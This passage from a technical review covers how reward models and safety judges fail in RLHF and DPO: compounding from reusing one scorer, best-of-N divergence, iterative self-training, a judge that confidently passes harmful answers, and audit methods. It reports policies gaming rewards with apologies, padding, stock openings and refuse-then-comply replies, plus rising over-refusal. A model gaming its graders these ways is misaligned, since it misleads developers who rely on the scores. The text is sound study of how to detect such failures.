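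The apology example has a real counterpart. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward model that had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. During reinforcement learning, the policy produced more and more apologies, which raised its reward, and training collapsed. The paper illustrates the case with a captioned figure but gives no measurements, so it shows that the failure can happen but not how often.

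A reward model might learn to favour apologies because chosen responses in safety data are often refusals, and refusals often begin with an apology. The model can therefore fit many of the labels by detecting the apology. If it then labels a candidate pool, it will favour apologetic responses, and a policy trained on those pairs will apologise too often even before the same model is used as its training reward.

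*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) includes similar examples of hacked responses. One reply opens with an apology and declines to help, which the paper labels over-cautious, and others are overlong replies about Christmas and cacti. More refusals lower the attack success rate, so that metric would not expose over-cautious hacking.

Reinforcement learning with a fixed reward model can still help. Huang and colleagues used a Skywork reward model to train two instruction-tuned models with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response's score with the average score of the other responses to the same prompt. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 22.9% to 28.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 15.5% to 21.9% for Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. However, the Qwen model's answers became 43% longer, and its MT-Bench score stayed at 6.4.

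Those runs had no earlier DPO stage, so they show the benefit of using a reward model once. To test reuse directly, researchers could train a policy on pairs labelled by scorer A, then continue training two copies of it, one with A as the reward and the other with an equally accurate scorer B. People would have to judge the results, since each scorer would give higher scores to the policy trained with it.

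### Picking the final answer with the same scorer

Best-of-N follows an even simpler rule. If no scores tie, it makes a response whose score is at quantile u more likely by a factor of N · u^(N−1), as an earlier section showed. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this factor over the selected responses, which is log N plus (N − 1) times the average of log u. For the best of N, log u averages −1/N, so

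KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 1.20 nats for best-of-8 and 1.84 for best-of-16.

Suppose a developer distils best-of-8 into the policy by training it until a single response has the same distribution as the best of eight from the original model. The finished system then samples 16 responses per request, and the same scorer picks the best. Each of the 16 is equivalent to the best of eight, so the user receives the equivalent of the best of 8 × 16 = 128 responses from the original model.

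| Distilled into the policy | Sampled at inference | Equivalent to | KL from the trained policy | KL from the original model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | Best-of-16 | 1.84 | 1.84 |
| Best-of-8 | 16 | Best-of-128 | 1.84 | 3.86 |
| Best-of-8 | 32 | Best-of-256 | 2.50 | 4.55 |

In the second row, the divergences of the two stages add up to only 3.04 nats, so even a developer who records both and adds them will underestimate the total divergence.

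The multiplication matters when the scorer has a rare blind spot. In the earlier example, 1% of the original model's responses hit a blind spot and outscored everything else, so best-of-16 picked one of them 15% of the time. After the policy is trained on best-of-8 picks, 7.7% of its responses hit the blind spot, and best-of-16 with the same scorer picks one of them 72% of the time. If a second scorer without the blind spot made the picks instead, 7.7% of them would hit it.

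The developer also gains less from the extra computation. With normally distributed scores, best-of-16 from the original model raises the expected score by 1.77 standard deviations. After best-of-8 distillation, best-of-16 adds only 1.17, because the first stage has already made the easier improvements.

Gui and colleagues found that selection by score was usually safe for pools of up to 32. But once a policy has been trained on the same scorer's choices, selecting from 32 of its outputs can be like selecting from a much larger pool drawn before training, and they didn't test pools that large.

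The calculation assumes that the scorer always gives a response the same score and that training reproduces the best-of-8 distribution exactly on every prompt. If different responses can tie, the KL formula gives an upper bound instead of the exact value. DPO on a finite set of best-versus-worst pairs only approximates the best-of-8 distribution. Depending on β and on when training stops, a policy trained with DPO on pools of eight might correspond to best-of-3 or best-of-30.

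### Grading the policy with the scorer that trained it

A higher score after training is almost guaranteed, so it says little about quality. The original model has a KL divergence of zero, so at the optimum of the reinforcement-learning objective

average new score − β · KL ≥ average original score.

The score therefore rises by at least β · KL, and would do so even if the reward model had assigned every response a random number. A rising score confirms only that the optimisation worked.

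To see what the scorer hides, write its score as r = q + e, where q is quality and e is the scorer's error. Training changes the average score by

change in r = change in q + change in e.

The score combines the response's quality with the scorer's error, and the scorer provides only the total. A gain of 2 points might mean that quality rose by 2, that quality and error each rose by 1, or that quality fell by 1 while the error grew by 3. New test prompts don't help separate the two, because the scorer makes the same kinds of errors on them as on the training prompts. They show whether the policy has memorised its training prompts. Checking the preference pairs with the scorer that labelled them is even less informative, because the labels came from its scores and it will reproduce every label.

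Reusing the scorer also distorts comparisons between training methods. Suppose one policy is trained on pairs labelled by scorer A, another on pairs labelled by scorer B, and both are graded with A. The first policy's measured gain then includes what it learned from A's errors, while the second's mostly excludes what it learned from B's. A developer would therefore tend to prefer the method whose training pairs were labelled by the evaluation scorer.

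A second scorer helps only as far as its errors differ. If the two scorers' errors are jointly normal, equally large and have correlation c, the second scorer sees

change in q + c · (change in e).

For the policy whose quality and error each rose by 1 point, the training scorer shows a gain of 2, an independent scorer shows 1, and a scorer with c = 0.5 shows 1.5. Scorers with different names and developers may still be closely related. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) points out that training a model on another LLM's labels passes on that LLM's blind spots. A reward model trained on GPT-4's preferences is therefore not a fully independent check on a policy that GPT-4 judged during training.

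*Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) used Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct as the judge that supplied the training reward. The models learned to raise their scores by writing very long replies, repeating recent turns word for word, asking superfluous questions and offering several alternative replies in brackets. Better filters and a length-based reward stopped some of these tricks, but the length reward introduced others. All the tricks were less effective when the judge was Claude Opus 4.5, which the researchers hadn't used in training because of its cost and rate limits. They give no figures for the difference. Claude is also a much stronger model, so the tricks might have been less effective even if it had been the training judge.

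A separate measure can also expose the problem during training. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) trained a reward model that writes critiques of responses. Part of the model's reward depended on how closely its critiques matched those written by people. At first this was measured by recall, the share of the human criticisms that the model also made. The model learned to produce a huge number of criticisms, which raised its training reward but lowered its benchmark results.

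The researchers then switched to a measure that also penalised irrelevant criticisms. Late in training, the model began repeating the same criticism, and the reward for its critiques rose while a separate reward for the outcome fell. Without the outcome reward, the run would have looked like a success. The team then instructed the model that compared critiques to check for repetition first. This fixes the repetition, but the policy could still learn other ways to exploit the reward.

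### Training the next reward model on the old one's labels

When a policy has changed too much for its old reward model to score reliably, a developer can have that model label the new policy's responses, then train a new reward model on those labels. At first this seems unable to help, because the labels contain only judgements the old model could already make.

Training a new reward model on pairs labelled by an old one can help if the old model's errors are mostly random. Its labels are then much more reliable for pairs of the highest- and lowest-scoring responses in a pool than for its average comparison. With many such pairs, the new model can average out the remaining random errors and apply what it has learned to closer comparisons. It is also trained on the kind of text that the current policy writes.

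*West-of-N* tested this approach by adding best-versus-worst pairs to the human comparisons. The researchers could also filter the pairs, keeping those where the reward model was most confident and the policy was reasonably likely to generate both responses. Reward models trained on the larger dataset improved on summarisation and dialogue about as much as they would have with a similar number of extra human comparisons. This is the clearest evidence that pairing a reward model's highest- and lowest-scored responses can help train a better reward model.

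The method kept the original human data, which limits how far the new model can drift on prompts that the data covers. But on prompts where the scorer tends to prefer the worse response, extreme pairs are less accurate than random ones, and a new reward model would learn that preference from unusually consistent examples.

Huang and colleagues obtained mixed results when they retrained reward models during reinforcement learning. At each step, they paired the highest- and lowest-scored responses to a prompt and used the pair to update the reward model. In one version, they updated only its final scoring layer. In their full method, R2M, the reward model also received the policy's internal activations as input. The table shows results with RLOO as the training algorithm.

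| Reward model | Llama-3-8B-Instruct, chat (length-controlled win rate) | Pythia-2.8B, summaries (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 28.4% | 75.3% |
| Trained further beforehand on existing preferences | 30.5% | 67.3% |
| Scoring layer retrained on its own pairs | 31.0% | 66.9% |
| R2M | 34.5% | 81.6% |

Retraining only the scoring layer improved chat results but hurt summarisation. The reward model's own labels were probably not the main reason for the drop, because further training on existing preferences lowered summarisation results almost as much. R2M improved results on both tasks. After training with the Llama policy, its reward model agreed with 78.6% of UltraFeedback's test labels, up from 72.3% for the fixed reward model.

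A reward model can become more accurate by learning from pairs that it ranked itself. Huang and colleagues attribute this to information in the policy's activations, which the fixed reward model did not receive. Updating only the scoring layer, without this information, brought a much smaller gain. The accuracy test is narrower than it looks, though, because UltraFeedback's labels came from GPT-4 and the dataset also supplied the chat training prompts.

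### Selecting again and again

The two-stage calculation extends to more rounds. If each round perfectly distilled the best of five responses, five rounds would be equivalent to picking the best of 3,125 responses from the original model. The final policy would be 7.05 nats from the original model, although each round would move it only 0.81 nats from the previous round's policy.

Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, analysed a softer form of selection. Their example is an image generator that shows users four pictures, of which each user picks one. The next model trains on the pictures that users picked. For K outputs with rewards r(x₁) to r(x_K), the probability of picking output i is

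e^(r(x_i)) / (e^(r(x₁)) + … + e^(r(x_K))).

As K becomes very large, each round multiplies an output's probability by e^r, apart from rescaling. After t rounds the factor is e^(t·r), the same factor as in the solution of KL-regularised training with β = 1/t, so ten rounds correspond to β = 0.1. Each round adds 1 to 1/β, just as each stage added its share in the two-stage case.

For any K, Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of e^r rises in each round by at least

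((K − 1)/K) · Var(e^r) / e^(r_max),

where Var is the variance over the current model's outputs and r_max is the highest reward the original model can reach. The model improves fastest when its outputs vary widely in reward. As the best outputs take over, the variance shrinks to zero and improvement stops. In the limit, the model produces only the original model's top-scoring outputs. The loop can't discover anything better than those, and if a blind spot put them at the top, the model will produce nothing else.

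The proof assumes that each new model reproduces its training distribution exactly. It also applies to models trained only on selected outputs, whereas DPO trains on rejected ones too. The team ran its experiments on toy data and CIFAR-10, a dataset of small images in ten classes, and did not test language models. In each of ten rounds, the team generated 50,000 images with the current model and kept 2,500.

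When the reward was a classifier's probability that the image showed an aeroplane, the model eventually produced only aeroplanes. In a second experiment, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whatever class it recognised. The classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mix of classes became steadily more uneven, even though the reward didn't specify a class. A reward model that scores some topics or writing styles slightly higher could similarly skew a policy's outputs towards them over many rounds.

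Fresh real data stabilises the loop. Suppose every round mixes selected outputs with data from a fixed source, and λ is the ratio of selected to fixed data. If λ < 1/(K − 1), Ferbach and colleagues prove that the model's KL divergence from the fixed source never exceeds

−log(1 − λ(K − 1)),

however many rounds follow. The condition means that selected outputs make up less than 1/K of the training data. With four outputs per choice and one-sixth of the data selected, the limit is 0.92 nats. The average of e^r still ends up higher than in the fixed source.

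This guarantee is conservative. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with real images, selected outputs made up a third of the data, which is more than the theorem allows when each is chosen from three or more candidates. The class proportions still stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off. The theorem also applies to a language model whose fixed source is human-written responses or samples from the original model. Mixing in such data limits how far the scorer's errors can move the policy, but doesn't correct them.

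### When several models share the data

Developers who build mixed pools train on responses from models that other developers have already optimised. *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (Zhang, Wei and Zhang, 2026) extends the theory to two models that train on a mixture of real data, unselected outputs and outputs that people have selected, and each model's mixture may include outputs from the other. The paper measures alignment as the average reward from a model's own users.

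If both models keep a large enough share of real data, the system settles at a stable point. Near that point, selecting more data for one model doesn't always improve its alignment. The other model's users may have different preferences, and its outputs can move the first model away from what the first model's users want. Even if the selected data improves the first model's alignment initially, the second model's response can reverse the effect.

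In the paper's worked example, one model writes captions and another draws images from them. Adding selected captions pushes the caption model roughly towards higher reward, but lowers its reward at the calculated equilibrium. The example proves less than it seems to, because under its own update rule a deviation from that equilibrium grows in one direction by a factor of about 1.6 per cycle, so repeated training would move away from it.

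An experiment with simulated models gives better support. Giving the first of two models more selected data improved that model whether the two influenced each other weakly or strongly. It also improved the second model when the influence was weak, but made it worse when the influence was strong. Zhang and colleagues also trained pairs of image models with opposite colour preferences and pairs of small Qwen models that summarised and paraphrased text. They report that more human selection doesn't necessarily improve alignment in such systems.

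All of this can happen without any error in the scorer, since each reward is by definition what that model's users want. It suggests that we can't assume outside responses will stabilise a loop the way real data does. If the other models learned from a reward model, their responses carry its preferences, whether it is the same reward model or a different one.

### Repetition without a scorer

Training a model on its own outputs doesn't necessarily strengthen its habits. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (*Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, 2026) gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, misanthropy or superstitious optimism, and then trained each new model on its predecessor's outputs. GPT-4o-mini graded the trait's strength from 1 to 100. The team counted a trait as amplified if it rose at least 15 points above its starting level in the fourth cycle or later.

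With ordinary supervised fine-tuning on chat responses, the traits mostly persisted or faded. Some grew stronger, but these increases were fragile. Superstitious optimism grew stronger when the first model had learned from 24 examples, but collapsed when it had learned from 26. Ten repeats of the 24-example run, using the same first model and new random seeds, all failed to reproduce the increase. Fine-tuning on free-form documents amplified traits in 12 of 270 trials.

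These results fit the formula from Ferbach and colleagues, in which selection strengthens a trait. The runs used supervised fine-tuning on every output, which corresponds to K = 1, so nothing was selected and the guaranteed increase is zero.

DPO gave a different result. In each cycle, the chosen responses came from the latest model and the rejected ones from the original model. When each cycle continued from the previous model's weights, traits reliably grew stronger across a wide range of settings. The judge usually still rated the responses as coherent, although the sentences became much shorter. When every cycle restarted from the original model, traits grew stronger in only one configuration, which used a constant learning rate and a large dataset, and the growth stopped after the second cycle.

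Restarting probably helped because a real training run moves the policy only a limited distance. Restarting returns the policy to the same starting point each time, whereas continuing lets the distances accumulate. The ideal DPO solution has no such limit. Let L be the log-ratio between the current model's probability of a response and the original model's. Apart from a constant, the ideal solution multiplies L by 1 + 1/β in each continued cycle and by 1/β in each restarted one. With β = 0.1, these factors are 11 and 10, so traits would grow rapidly with or without restarting.

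The experiments were small, with 12 test questions per trait, and none used a reward model. The DPO runs used the newer model's responses as the chosen ones. The multi-round procedure described earlier continues from the previous policy's weights, as the runs with amplification did, and adds a scorer that selects in the same direction every time. The finding that iterative fine-tuning is mostly harmless therefore doesn't extend to this procedure. Restarting each round from the original model might help here too, but the chosen responses would still come from a policy that the scorer had already shaped, and Roe and colleagues didn't test restarts combined with a scorer.

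## How can scorer failures be detected and reduced?

The most dependable check is to have people read some of the pairs and some of the trained policy's answers. A second scorer costs less but catches only the errors it doesn't share with the first, and safety judges have many errors in common. Ensembles, retraining and written penalties each remove some errors and leave others. Most of the evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where the scorer supplies the reward, so conclusions about preference pairs are partly inferred.

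### Harmful answers that a judge passes with confidence

Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Reward*, tested the commercial model Jev as a safety judge before and during reinforcement learning. Jev reads a prompt and a response and returns the probability p that the response is harmful. Its confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p. A developer can accept the confident verdicts and send the others to a stronger, more expensive judge. The team set the confidence threshold at 0.93, so a response passes without going to the stronger judge when p is below 0.07.

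If Jev gives a harmful response a p of 0.02, the response is never sent to the stronger judge. On WildGuardTest, a set of human-labeled responses, Jev confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful responses (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. Raising the limit to 0.99 would reduce the misses to 1.9%, but it would send 63% of all responses to the stronger judge instead of 19%.

Open guard classifiers missed many of the harmful responses that Jev missed. The team adjusted each classifier's confidence limits so that it was unsure about 19.4% of responses, as Jev was. Llama-Guard-3 then confidently missed 10.9% of the harmful responses. If its errors were independent of Jev's, it would have missed about 3 of the 30 that Jev missed, but it missed 15. WildGuard, another classifier, missed 16. Requiring both Jev and Llama-Guard-3 to pass a response confidently would therefore still let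 half of Jev's misses through.

### Four stages of validation

The team proposes checking a judge in four stages:

1. **Before training**, fix the wording of the judge's question and the confidence limit. The limit is the lowest one at which at least 95% of confident verdicts are correct on 100 labelled responses.
2. **Offline**, compare the judge with human labels to see whether its confident errors are misses or false alarms. Check whether other classifiers share them, and whether a sentence claiming that a response is safe changes the verdict.
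3. **During training**, track how much harm the judge passes, using two other judges that have no part in the reward.
4. **After training**, have people label a sample of the policy's late responses, including many that the judge passed and another judge flagged.

The team set only the first rule in advance. It drew the other criteria from this study, so the study can't independently test them.

Vendors also update their judges. Rescoring all 4,324 offline responses with Jev's next version cost $0.14 and produced 29 confident misses, down from 30, so the update hadn't removed the weakness.

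### Less harm, but more of it hidden

For the third stage, Lee and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO, an algorithm that compares each response's reward with the average for its group. At each of 300 steps, the policy generated eight responses to each of 32 prompts. On harmful prompts, the reward was 1 − p. On other prompts, Jev rewarded the policy for not refusing, and some runs added a score for helpfulness.

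The main reference judge, Qwen3Guard, supplied the figures for one Llama run below.

| Responses to harmful prompts | First 50 steps | Steps 150 to 299 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 10.3% | 3.0% |
| Harmful and confidently passed by Jev | 1.48% | 0.54% |
| Passed harm as a share of all harm | 14.3% | 18.1% |

The amount of harm that Jev passed fell by 64%, while the amount it flagged or was unsure about fell by 72%, so passed harm made up a larger share of the harm that remained. The amount of passed harm fell in all 11 runs with this kind of reward, and the drop was statistically clear in seven. Its share rose in nine of the 11, so someone who watched only the share might have stopped runs that were getting safer.

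A yes-or-no reward, which gave a response 1 if p was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise, did worse. Passed harm rose in both runs, from 2.41% to 3.93% and from 2.00% to 3.74%. This met the team's criterion for failure, a statistically clear increase. But attack success on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, fell from 28.7% to about 16.5%, so a developer who relied on that benchmark would have accepted the reward.

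One likely reason is that a yes-or-no reward discards most of the judge's information. In 92% of the groups for harmful prompts, all eight responses got the same reward, which gives GRPO no training signal. With the probability as the reward, this happened in 70 to 75% of groups. The explanation is incomplete, because the team tried Jev's yes-or-no reward only on Llama. Yes-or-no verdicts from another judge raised passed harm on Llama, though not clearly, and lowered it on Qwen.

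None of these runs used Jev to label preference pairs, so the rates don't apply to DPO. The judge's blind spot would matter there too, because a harmful response that it passes with high confidence can become the chosen one.

### What the human audit found

Two annotators labelled 200 responses from the last 50 steps of two Llama runs. The sample included 60 that Jev had confidently passed and Qwen3Guard had flagged. Only 13.3% of those 60 were harmful by the final human label (95% interval 5.0 to 23.3%). Qwen3Guard's estimate of the harm Jev missed was therefore seven to nine times too high. Its estimates may still show whether missed harm is rising or falling, but the audit can't confirm that because it covered only the end of training.

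The two annotators also disagreed. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. When they disagreed, the final label was usually the one given by a designated annotator. The 13.3% figure would rise to 33.3% if a response counted as harmful when either annotator labeled it harmful, and fall to zero if both had to.

This makes the results for stronger judges hard to interpret. By the final label, 10 of the responses that Jev had confidently passed were harmful. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one. The judges may miss the same kinds of harm, or their ratings may have agreed with those of the annotator who thought the responses were harmless.

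Checking with a second model helped more when Jev was unsure. GPT-4o mini caught seven of nine harmful responses but also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. GPT-5.6 Sol caught eight and flagged 26% of the harmless ones.

### Ensembles

An ensemble scores each response with several reward models and combines the results. Averaging cancels errors that differ between the models. If each of k scorers has error variance e² and any two have errors with correlation c, the variance of the average error is

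e² · (1 + (k − 1) · c) / k.

Averaging five scorers with independent errors reduces the error variance to a fifth of a single scorer's. If the errors are correlated at c = 0.5, averaging five scorers reduces it only to 0.6 of the original, and adding more scorers can't bring it below half, the level that two independent scorers reach. In the earlier example, where a single scorer has a correlation of 0.7 with quality, the average of five scorers has a correlation of 0.91 if their errors are independent and 0.78 if c = 0.5.

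A developer can also score each response with several reward models and use the lowest score, so that a bad response isn't chosen just because one model overrates it. This fails when every model overrates the same bad response. It can also increase over-refusal, because one over-cautious model can give a low score to a good answer to a safe request.

Coste and colleagues reported in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) that using several reward models together helps reduce overoptimization. Eisenstein and colleagues concluded in *Helping or Herding?* (2023) that ensembles reduce reward hacking but don't eliminate it. Duan, Rong and colleagues used an ensemble as a baseline for two small Gemma models and two amounts of training data in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026). The table shows accuracy on RewardBench's safety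 items.

| Base model and training comparisons | One reward model | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, 40,000 | 59.9% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2B, 400,000 | 73.8% | 73.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 40,000 | 80.9% | 81.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 400,000 | 83.2% | 83.8% |

More data improved safety accuracy far more than the ensemble did. This would make sense if the models in the ensemble learned from the same comparisons, because they would then learn the same mistakes. But these tests only measured accuracy, and an ensemble might still help once a policy starts to exploit one model's errors.

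Duan and colleagues instead changed the reward model, building each score from a small number of non-negative factors so that the model would rely less on features such as length. With 40,000 comparisons, this raised the first Gemma model's safety accuracy from 59.9% to 80.9%. The same change left the safety accuracy of a strong 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model almost unchanged, at 92.6% compared with 92.7%. A better design can apparently make up for weak training, but the strong model had little room to improve on this test.

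An ensemble of five reward models needs five times as many scoring passes as a single model, and the developer has to train and store all five. The developer can reduce this work by scoring only the selected pairs with a second model and sending the pairs on which the two models disagree to human readers. But the readers won't see pairs that both models mislabel.

### A scorer kept for evaluation

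Keeping one scorer out of labelling, training and selection avoids the compounding described in the previous section. Lee and colleagues held out two reference judges, and needed the second because the two judges' results differed. When WildGuard supplied the reward, passed harm barely changed according to Qwen3Guard but rose in both runs according to gpt-oss-120b, from 0.95% to 2.01% in one of them.

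Most of the responses behind this increase opened with a refusal and then gave the requested content. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such responses unsafe, so a developer who checked only with Qwen3Guard would have concluded that WildGuard was working. No human audited these runs, so gpt-oss-120b may have been too strict. But StrongReject scores also ended above the untrained model's, which suggests that some of the harm was real.

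An evaluator can also fail by returning no score. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports that its LLM judge, a Claude model, declined to grade two of six safety questions, whatever the answer. The software averaged the other four, and eight earlier result files had the same gap. Reporting the number of scored items next to each average would have exposed the missing scores.

Using a held-out scorer requires little beyond running its scoring passes, of which Qwen3Guard made 76,800 per run in the Jev study. The scorer also has to stay out of development decisions. If the developer tries 20 datasets and keeps the one the scorer rates highest, the scorer's errors influence the final policy through that choice, as with the winner's curse.

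### Penalties that follow the policy

Reward hacking often produces habits that a reader can recognise, such as opening every answer in the same way. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, had a language model look for such habits during reinforcement learning. Every five steps, it read 32 of the policy's responses with their reward-model scores and could add one penalty to a list. A smaller judge then checked every new response against the list. The reward became

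r − 0.5 × (number of penalties that the response triggers),

where r is the reward model's score. The system dropped a penalty once the policy stopped triggering it.

The team trained a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters on two tasks and measured quality with external benchmarks. MindEval rates simulated counselling conversations from 1 to 6, and EQ-Bench rates stories from 0 to 100.

| Task and reward | Best benchmark score | Score after 200 steps |
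|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 |
| Counselling, with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 |
| Stories, reward model alone | 58.9 | 54.8 |
| Stories, with penalties | 62.1 | 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell. Eventually, about 60% of the counselling replies began with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic". The same model, GLM 5.2, both wrote the penalties and judged the benchmark conversations, which might have favoured the penalised policy. To check this, the team had two other judges rate the counselling conversations, and both found a similar advantage for the penalised policy.

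The method can penalize a habit only after it has appeared, and it depends on what the language model labels a flaw. Some of the counselling penalties discouraged hedged observations and qualified questions. Fein and colleagues found that reward models already undervalue expressions of doubt, so such penalties could make that bias worse. The judge also has to check every response, about 100,000 per run.

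These experiments did not involve preference pairs or harmful requests. A developer could adapt the idea by asking a language model what the chosen responses in a dataset have in common that the rejected ones lack. People would then decide which of those features matter. The margin and length filters described earlier each target one feature chosen in advance, while this method would search for others. Nobody appears to have tested it on DPO data.

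### Retraining the scorer on new outputs

Once a developer has a list of habits that the policy exploited, they can train the reward model to score those habits lower. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counselling. They built about 15,000 new pairs using responses from training. The chosen response in each pair triggered no penalty and scored in the top quarter under the old reward model, while the rejected one triggered at least one penalty. They added these pairs to the original 30,000 and trained a new reward model.

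The new reward model didn't solve the problem. When it supplied the reward, the benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward kept climbing. The habits that emerged were mostly different from the earlier ones. Accuracy on the reward-model test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%, and showed neither the effect of the new training nor the remaining weaknesses.

Part of the reason may be how the team chose the new pairs. Every chosen response had to score well under the old model, so any of that model's errors that weren't on the penalty list could pass into the new labels. Human labels on the new outputs would avoid this but cost far more. Huang and colleagues updated their reward model throughout training and also got mixed results, except when they gave the model extra information about the policy.

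### Explicit rules for safety

A reward model trained on general comparisons has to learn from them when refusing is better than answering. Developers can instead write the rule down. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) starts with requests already labeled harmful or benign. An LLM judge picks the response that complies better if the request is benign, and the better deflection if it is harmful. A deflection is a response that offers safe information on a related subject. The judge's choice determines which response is labeled chosen and which rejected for DPO.

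Under this rule, the judge no longer has to weigh helpfulness against harm. In the earlier example about killing a frozen process, labeling the request as benign would let the good answer beat the refusal regardless of the answer's safety grade. The rule serves the same purpose as separate safety scores, but it relies on knowing the type of request instead of an absolute grade for each response.

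Lee and colleagues describe a related method, Rule Based Rewards (Mu and colleagues, 2024), in which an LLM grades responses against rules that developers can combine.

The approach shifts the difficulty to labeling requests correctly. If a borderline request is mislabeled, the rule will reliably choose the wrong response. The judge can still mistake a warning followed by instructions for a deflection. Paulus and colleagues report a policy that was safer and more helpful, but they trained it against a second model that kept rewriting the requests to defeat it, so the improvement can't be credited to the rule alone.

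Comparing responses also takes more compute than scoring them. A judge that compares every pair in a pool of 16 responses makes 120 judgements, although finding only the best one takes 15. The team prefers comparisons anyway because LLM judges choose between two responses more reliably than they assign numbers.

### Auditing pairs by hand

The direct way to estimate how many pairs are mislabeled is to read a random sample of them. The reader should see the two responses in random order, without labels or scores, and be able to answer that both are harmful or that neither is better. Without the "both are harmful" option, a correctly ranked pair of harmful responses would count as a good pair.

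Suppose the reader finds 10 mislabelled pairs among 100. The best estimate of the true rate is 10%, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 18%, or between 5,000 and 18,000 mislabelled pairs in a dataset of 100,000. If the true rate were 4.9%, a sample of 100 would contain 10 or more mislabelled pairs only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 17.6%, the sample would contain 10 or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

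Reading 400 pairs and finding 40 errors narrows the interval for the error rate to about 7% to 13%. Reading four times as many pairs roughly halves the width of the interval. If 100 pairs contain no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as 3.6%.

These intervals account only for sampling error. In the Jev audit, the result was either 0% or 33% depending on the annotator, a far bigger change than a larger sample would have made. Two people should therefore read at least some of the same pairs, and the developer should report how often they disagree.

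### Separate samples for harmful and borderline prompts

A random sample of pairs provides almost no information about rare kinds of prompt. In the LLM-jp-4 data, the dedicated safety source supplied less than 1% of the pairs, so a random sample of 100 would contain no pairs from that source 46% of the time. If 40% of the safety pairs had the wrong label, they would add only 0.3 percentage points to the error rate of the whole dataset.

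The solution is to sample each kind of prompt separately. In this invented example, a reader checks 100 pairs of each kind.

| Prompts | Share of dataset | Mislabelled | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98% | 5 of 100 | 2% to 11% |
| Harmful | 1% | 30 of 100 | 21% to 40% |
| Borderline but safe | 1% | 20 of 100 | 13% to 29% |

Almost a third of the harmful prompts have the wrong label, but weighting each rate by its share gives an overall error rate of 5.4%, which might look acceptable.

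Harmful and borderline prompts should also be sampled separately, because errors on harmful prompts push the policy towards compliance, while errors on borderline prompts push it towards needless refusal. In the Jev study, the probability reward lowered the Qwen model's attack success rate on HarmBench from 24% to about 5%. Over the same training, its refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe prompts that look harmful, rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other, an increase that a combined figure could have hidden.

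Under the yes-or-no reward, passed harm rose by 5.2 and 6.7 points on medical and mental-health prompts, but by only 1.1 and 1.2 points on other harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues looked for this split after seeing the results, and it was clear with only one of their two reference judges, so it is better treated as a reason to sample medical and mental-health prompts than as an established weakness.

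Which pairs to read also depends on the purpose. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue that the most useful pairs to label are those whose preferred response is still in doubt. Their method picks the pair with the largest value of

(uncertainty about the margin) − (size of the estimated margin).

This is a good way to use labels to improve a scorer, but a poor way to estimate its error rate, since it deliberately selects hard cases. It could also miss a blind spot like Jev's, where the scorer is confidently wrong. The theory assumes that the scorer's form can represent people's true preferences, which may not hold for a scorer with a systematic blind spot. An audit therefore needs some random pairs, and some that the scorer judges confidently but another scorer judges differently.

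### Good training figures and unchanged behaviour

Correct labels don't guarantee that the policy learns from them. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* reports the figures for one of its failed DPO attempts, on the first generation of the Portuguese model. The attempt used no reward model. Each pair contrasted a refusal with a harmful answer that the model had written, and β was 0.1.

After 153 steps, the chosen response's implicit reward exceeded the rejected response's by an average of 1.03, and it was higher in nearly 100% of the training pairs. The model then refused none of 16 harmful requests that it hadn't seen in training. It also complied with all four training requests that the team tried.

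The two results are compatible because DPO's implicit reward measures change from the reference model. The refusals had an average implicit reward of 0.85, which with β = 0.1 is a log-ratio of 8.5, so a typical refusal had become about 5,000 times as likely. For a 50-token refusal, that means each token became less than 20% more likely on average. The harmful answers had a log-ratio of about −1.8, so they were still about one-sixth as likely as before. If the model had almost never refused before training, complying could easily remain its most probable response.

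Training accuracy is even less informative, because a pair counts as correct once the refusal has gained slightly more than the harmful answer, even if the harmful answer is still far more likely.

With only 16 test requests, the true refusal rate could have been as high as a fifth, still far below what a training accuracy of 100% might suggest. The team later trained its second-generation model directly on refusals, mixed with helpful answers and general data, and tested it on larger sets. It refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests and 9.2% of 184 safe ones. The automatic check counted six responses to harmful requests as failures to refuse. People who read them found that four were refusals in unexpected wording and one was a real failure.
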